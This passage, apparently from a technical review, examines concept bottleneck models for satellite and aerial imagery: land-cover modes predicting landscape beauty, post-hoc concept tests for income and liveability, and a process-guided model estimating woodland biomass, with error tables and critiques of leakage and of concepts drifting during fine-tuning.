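The learned constant *b* is 4.65. "Urban" has one active mode, with a weight of −0.94. The other types have two each: −1.08 and +0.07 for agriculture, −0.17 and +1.39 for natural areas, −0.68 and +1.18 for wetlands, and +0.11 and +1.19 for water. If a square contains a town and the less scenic kind of farmland, both fully active, its predicted beauty is 4.65 − 0.94 − 1.08 = 2.63. If it contains the more scenic kinds of natural area and wetland, also fully active, its predicted beauty is 4.65 + 1.39 + 1.18 = 7.22.

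The modes have no names, so the researchers interpreted them using a more detailed land-cover map that the model had not been trained on. The more scenic mode for natural areas was active in 76% of the squares with bare rock, and the less scenic one in 59% of those with coniferous forest. These matches are informative, but the explanation is partly circular. The model separates the modes because doing so helps it predict beauty, so part of its explanation for an area's beauty is that the area belongs to the more beautiful kind of natural area.

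The table gives the typical error in predicted beauty on the 10-point scale. The last three models receive the true land-cover labels and no image.

| Model | Error |
|---|---|
| Direct model | 1.027 |
| Bottleneck, one mode per type | 1.080 |
| Bottleneck, three modes per type | 1.038 |
| Weighted sum of the five true labels | 1.150 |
| Decision trees on the five true labels | 1.081 |
| Decision trees on the detailed true labels | 1.061 |

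The bottleneck with three modes almost matched the direct model. It also recognised land cover better than a network trained only for that task, with an F1 of 0.872 compared with 0.846.

The comparison with the true labels shows that the concept scores contain more information than whether each land-cover type is present. A bottleneck with one mode has the same form as the weighted sum of true labels, but its error is lower. Levering suggests that the network subtly changes the land-cover scores in ways that help to predict beauty, which is leakage. Some of this leakage may be fairly harmless, because the score may reflect how much woodland a square contains, while the true label only records that there is some.

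### Adding the concepts after training

All these bottlenecks need concept labels for the area under study. In *Contrastive Pretraining for Visual Concept Explanations of Socioeconomic Outcomes*, Obadic, Levering and colleagues (2024) object to this requirement and to the assumption that the concepts are strongly related to the target. They instead explain a model that has already been trained. They tested their method on household income in Paris, using 18,446 aerial images, and on the Dutch liveability data.

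The network first learns to give images with similar target values similar embeddings. For example, if three images show areas with average household incomes of €30,000, €32,000 and €60,000, training makes the first image's embedding more similar to the second's than to the third's. The researchers then freeze the network and fit a weighted sum that predicts income from the embedding.

Concepts come in only after that. The researchers took images of seven kinds of surface from a French land-cover collection, including water, agriculture and dense housing. With the method of Kim and colleagues, they found a direction for each concept and measured whether moving an image that way raises the prediction. The result for a concept is

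(number of images whose prediction rises) / (number of images).

A value of 0.8 for natural vegetation would mean that a shift towards vegetation raises the predicted income for 80% of the images, but it would not measure the size of the increase. Researchers can calculate the value separately for poorer and richer areas, which is useful because a concept may not have the same effect everywhere. Obadic and colleagues cite an earlier heatmap study of French cities in which residential areas could indicate high or low income, depending on the place.

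The initial arrangement improved the income model's R² from 0.55 to 0.65, but the liveability model's R² stayed at 0.49. The Dutch bottleneck reached 0.67 on the same test places, but so did the direct model in that study, so the difference doesn't come from the bottleneck. Kendall's τ was about the same, at 0.53.

With this method, researchers can test a new concept without retraining the model, using only example images, which can come from another source. But the model's prediction need not depend on the concepts. Seven land-cover patterns may account for only a small part of the estimated income, and the method does not show how large that part is. Researchers also cannot correct a concept score for a particular neighbourhood, because the method does not produce one.

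The choice of concept images can also affect the result, as Ramaswamy and colleagues found with scene photographs. The concept images here are from France and have a ground sampling distance of 0.2 metres, compared with 1 metre for the Dutch photographs. A direction that represents dense housing in French images may represent something slightly different in Dutch ones.

Arranging the images by income also makes it harder to tell which concepts the model used. Obadic and colleagues report that the embeddings lie roughly along a line from low to high values. If they lay exactly on a line, an image could only move up or down the income scale. The direction for "dense housing" would then show whether densely built areas tend to be rich or poor, but not whether the model had used housing density.

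### Woodland biomass from canopy and stems

For biomass, researchers can choose concepts that people measure in the field. Above-ground biomass density is the dry mass of vegetation above the soil per hectare. Measuring it directly means cutting down, drying and weighing the trees, so ecologists usually measure properties such as tree height and trunk thickness, and calculate the mass with equations fitted to data from weighed trees.

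Asiyabi, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Guided Concept Bottleneck Model*, apply the same reasoning to the dry woodlands and savannas of southern and central Africa. Their model first estimates three concepts: canopy cover (the share of the ground under tree crowns), canopy height, and stem density (the number of stems per hectare). It then estimates biomass from these. Its inputs are radar and optical satellite images, longitude and latitude. The radar's long waves pass through the leaves and bounce off trunks and large branches, so the signal rises with biomass until the vegetation becomes dense.

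Each concept has its own copy of the same kind of network, which is useful because the labels come from different sources. GEDI, a laser instrument on the International Space Station, measures canopy cover and height in circles 25 metres wide, which provides labels for about 8.7 million image patches. The labels for stem density and biomass come from field plots where people have counted and measured the trees, and only 8,098 plots are available for training. The laser circles and the plots rarely overlap, so almost no examples have labels for all three concepts and the target.

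### Training with missing labels

The training schemes of Koh and colleagues assume that each image has a full list of concept labels and a target. Asiyabi and colleagues instead give each kind of label its own term in the loss:

Σ_j α_j · L_j(g_j(x), c_j) + β · L_Y(f(g_1(x), …, g_k(x)), y),

where g_j is the predictor for concept *j*, and the weights α_j and β set how much each term counts. If an image lacks a label, the corresponding term is left out. An image with only laser measurements then trains the predictors for cover and height, and an image of a field plot trains the one for stem density. The landscape model uses a simpler version of this idea. All of its 121,067 squares have land-cover labels but only 83,374 have beauty ratings, and the beauty loss is zero for the rest.

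The researchers train the biomass model in two stages. They first train each concept predictor on its own labels, then connect the concept predictors to the final predictor and train the whole model on the biomass of the field plots. This second stage also changes the concept predictors, and the researchers mention no loss for the concepts when they describe it.

### Results on 162 plots

The researchers tested the model on all 162 plots of exactly one hectare, the size they consider most reliable. The table gives the root mean squared error and the mean bias in tonnes per hectare (Mg/ha). A negative bias means the estimates are too low on average.

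| Model or map | Error | Mean bias |
|---|---|---|
| Process-guided bottleneck | 21.8 | +1.5 |
| Ordinary bottleneck | 24.3 | +2.8 |
| Black box | 25.5 | +4.0 |
| GEDI biomass map | 19.7 | −8.0 |
| European Space Agency biomass map | 38.5 | −27.9 |

The reported biases imply an average biomass of about 46 Mg/ha on these plots, so even the process-guided model's error is nearly half the average. Some of that error comes from the reference values, which are estimates with wide margins of error.

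The GEDI map has the lowest error but underestimates biomass by 8 Mg/ha on average. Asiyabi and colleagues consider this a serious fault because the map does worst where biomass is high, and those areas hold most of the carbon. The comparison is rough because the GEDI map has values for only 110 of the 162 plots, each averaged over a square kilometre, and the European map has values for 123. Both maps are global, while the new model was built for this region.

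About a third of the plots are unusual, either because they are far from most of the training plots or have an uncommon combination of stem density and biomass. On these plots, the mean bias was 7.2 Mg/ha for the process-guided model, 9.1 for the ordinary bottleneck and 14.5 for the black box.

The researchers credit both the ecological structure of their model and its additional labels, but the experiment can't separate their effects. The black box was trained only on the biomass of 8,098 plots, with none of the 8.7 million laser-labelled patches. The ordinary bottleneck was trained with 8,098 of those patches, about one in a thousand, and its concept predictors stayed fixed while the final predictor was trained. A fairer comparison would train a black box to predict cover, height and stem density as side tasks, using all the same labels. When Koh and colleagues made a similar comparison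 for knee x-rays, most of the bottleneck's advantage disappeared.

The extra labels might also explain the results on unusual plots. A plot far from any other training plot may still be close to many laser measurements, in which case the process-guided model would have learned from similar vegetation nearby.

The figures for all three models may also be slightly too good, because the researchers kept the version of each model that did best on validation data, and the 162 plots appear to be that data.

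### How much ecology is in the model?

Asiyabi and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the better results on unusual plots. They argue that a new region or sensor may change the images but not the relation between the concepts and biomass, so a model that has learned this relation should still work. This requires the concepts to be complete, but the list omits trunk thickness, which ecologists use to calculate biomass. Two woodlands with the same cover, height and number of stems can differ in biomass if one has thicker trunks. The researchers also note that the equations linking tree measurements to biomass vary considerably from site to site.

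The ecological knowledge lies mainly in the choice of concepts. The model learns from data how to combine them and contains no ecological equation. For example, the supplement describes no rule that estimated biomass must rise with canopy height. The loss has a monotonicity term, but it only keeps the model's low, middle and high estimates of the same quantity in order.

According to the supplement, the final part of the network also receives "other latent features", which are unnamed numbers computed from the images. Debot and Marra would call this a side channel, so the three concepts may not account for the whole estimate.

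### Do the concepts survive fine-tuning?

The second training stage could change what the concept scores measure. Suppose the trees in a woodland are 10 metres tall but have unusually thick trunks, so the model estimates too little biomass. Training can reduce this error by raising the height score to 12 metres, which makes the height score wrong.

Asiyabi and colleagues state that the concepts keep their ecological meaning, but neither the paper nor its supplement gives the accuracy of the concept scores after fine-tuning. Their evidence is a set of correlations. Estimated cover and height have a correlation of about 0.94, which the researchers take as a sign that the predictors are reliable and have captured causal relationships. Tall woodlands do tend to have dense canopies, but the correlation would also be high if both scores had drifted towards biomass. GEDI measures cover and height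 in the same places, so the researchers could check whether the measured values are as closely correlated as the estimates. They could also compare the fine-tuned scores directly with laser measurements kept out of training.

Correlations don't show which concepts the final predictor uses, either. Estimated biomass has a correlation of 0.88 with canopy height, 0.85 with cover and 0.67 with stem density, so the researchers infer that the canopy influences the model's estimates more than the number of stems does. But cover and height are so closely related that the final predictor could ignore one of them and estimated biomass would still be correlated with both. Changing the height score while leaving the other two alone would show how much the estimate depends on height.

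The meaning of the scores also matters for repairing the model. Asiyabi and colleagues suggest that if the canopy height estimates are consistently too high or too low, someone could correct that predictor without retraining the rest of the model. This is an advantage over a black box if the final predictor treats the score as a height. But if the final predictor adapted to a distorted score during fine-tuning, a more accurate height could make the biomass estimate worse. Koh and colleagues saw predictions get worse in this way when they gave true concept values to a model trained with a very small λ.
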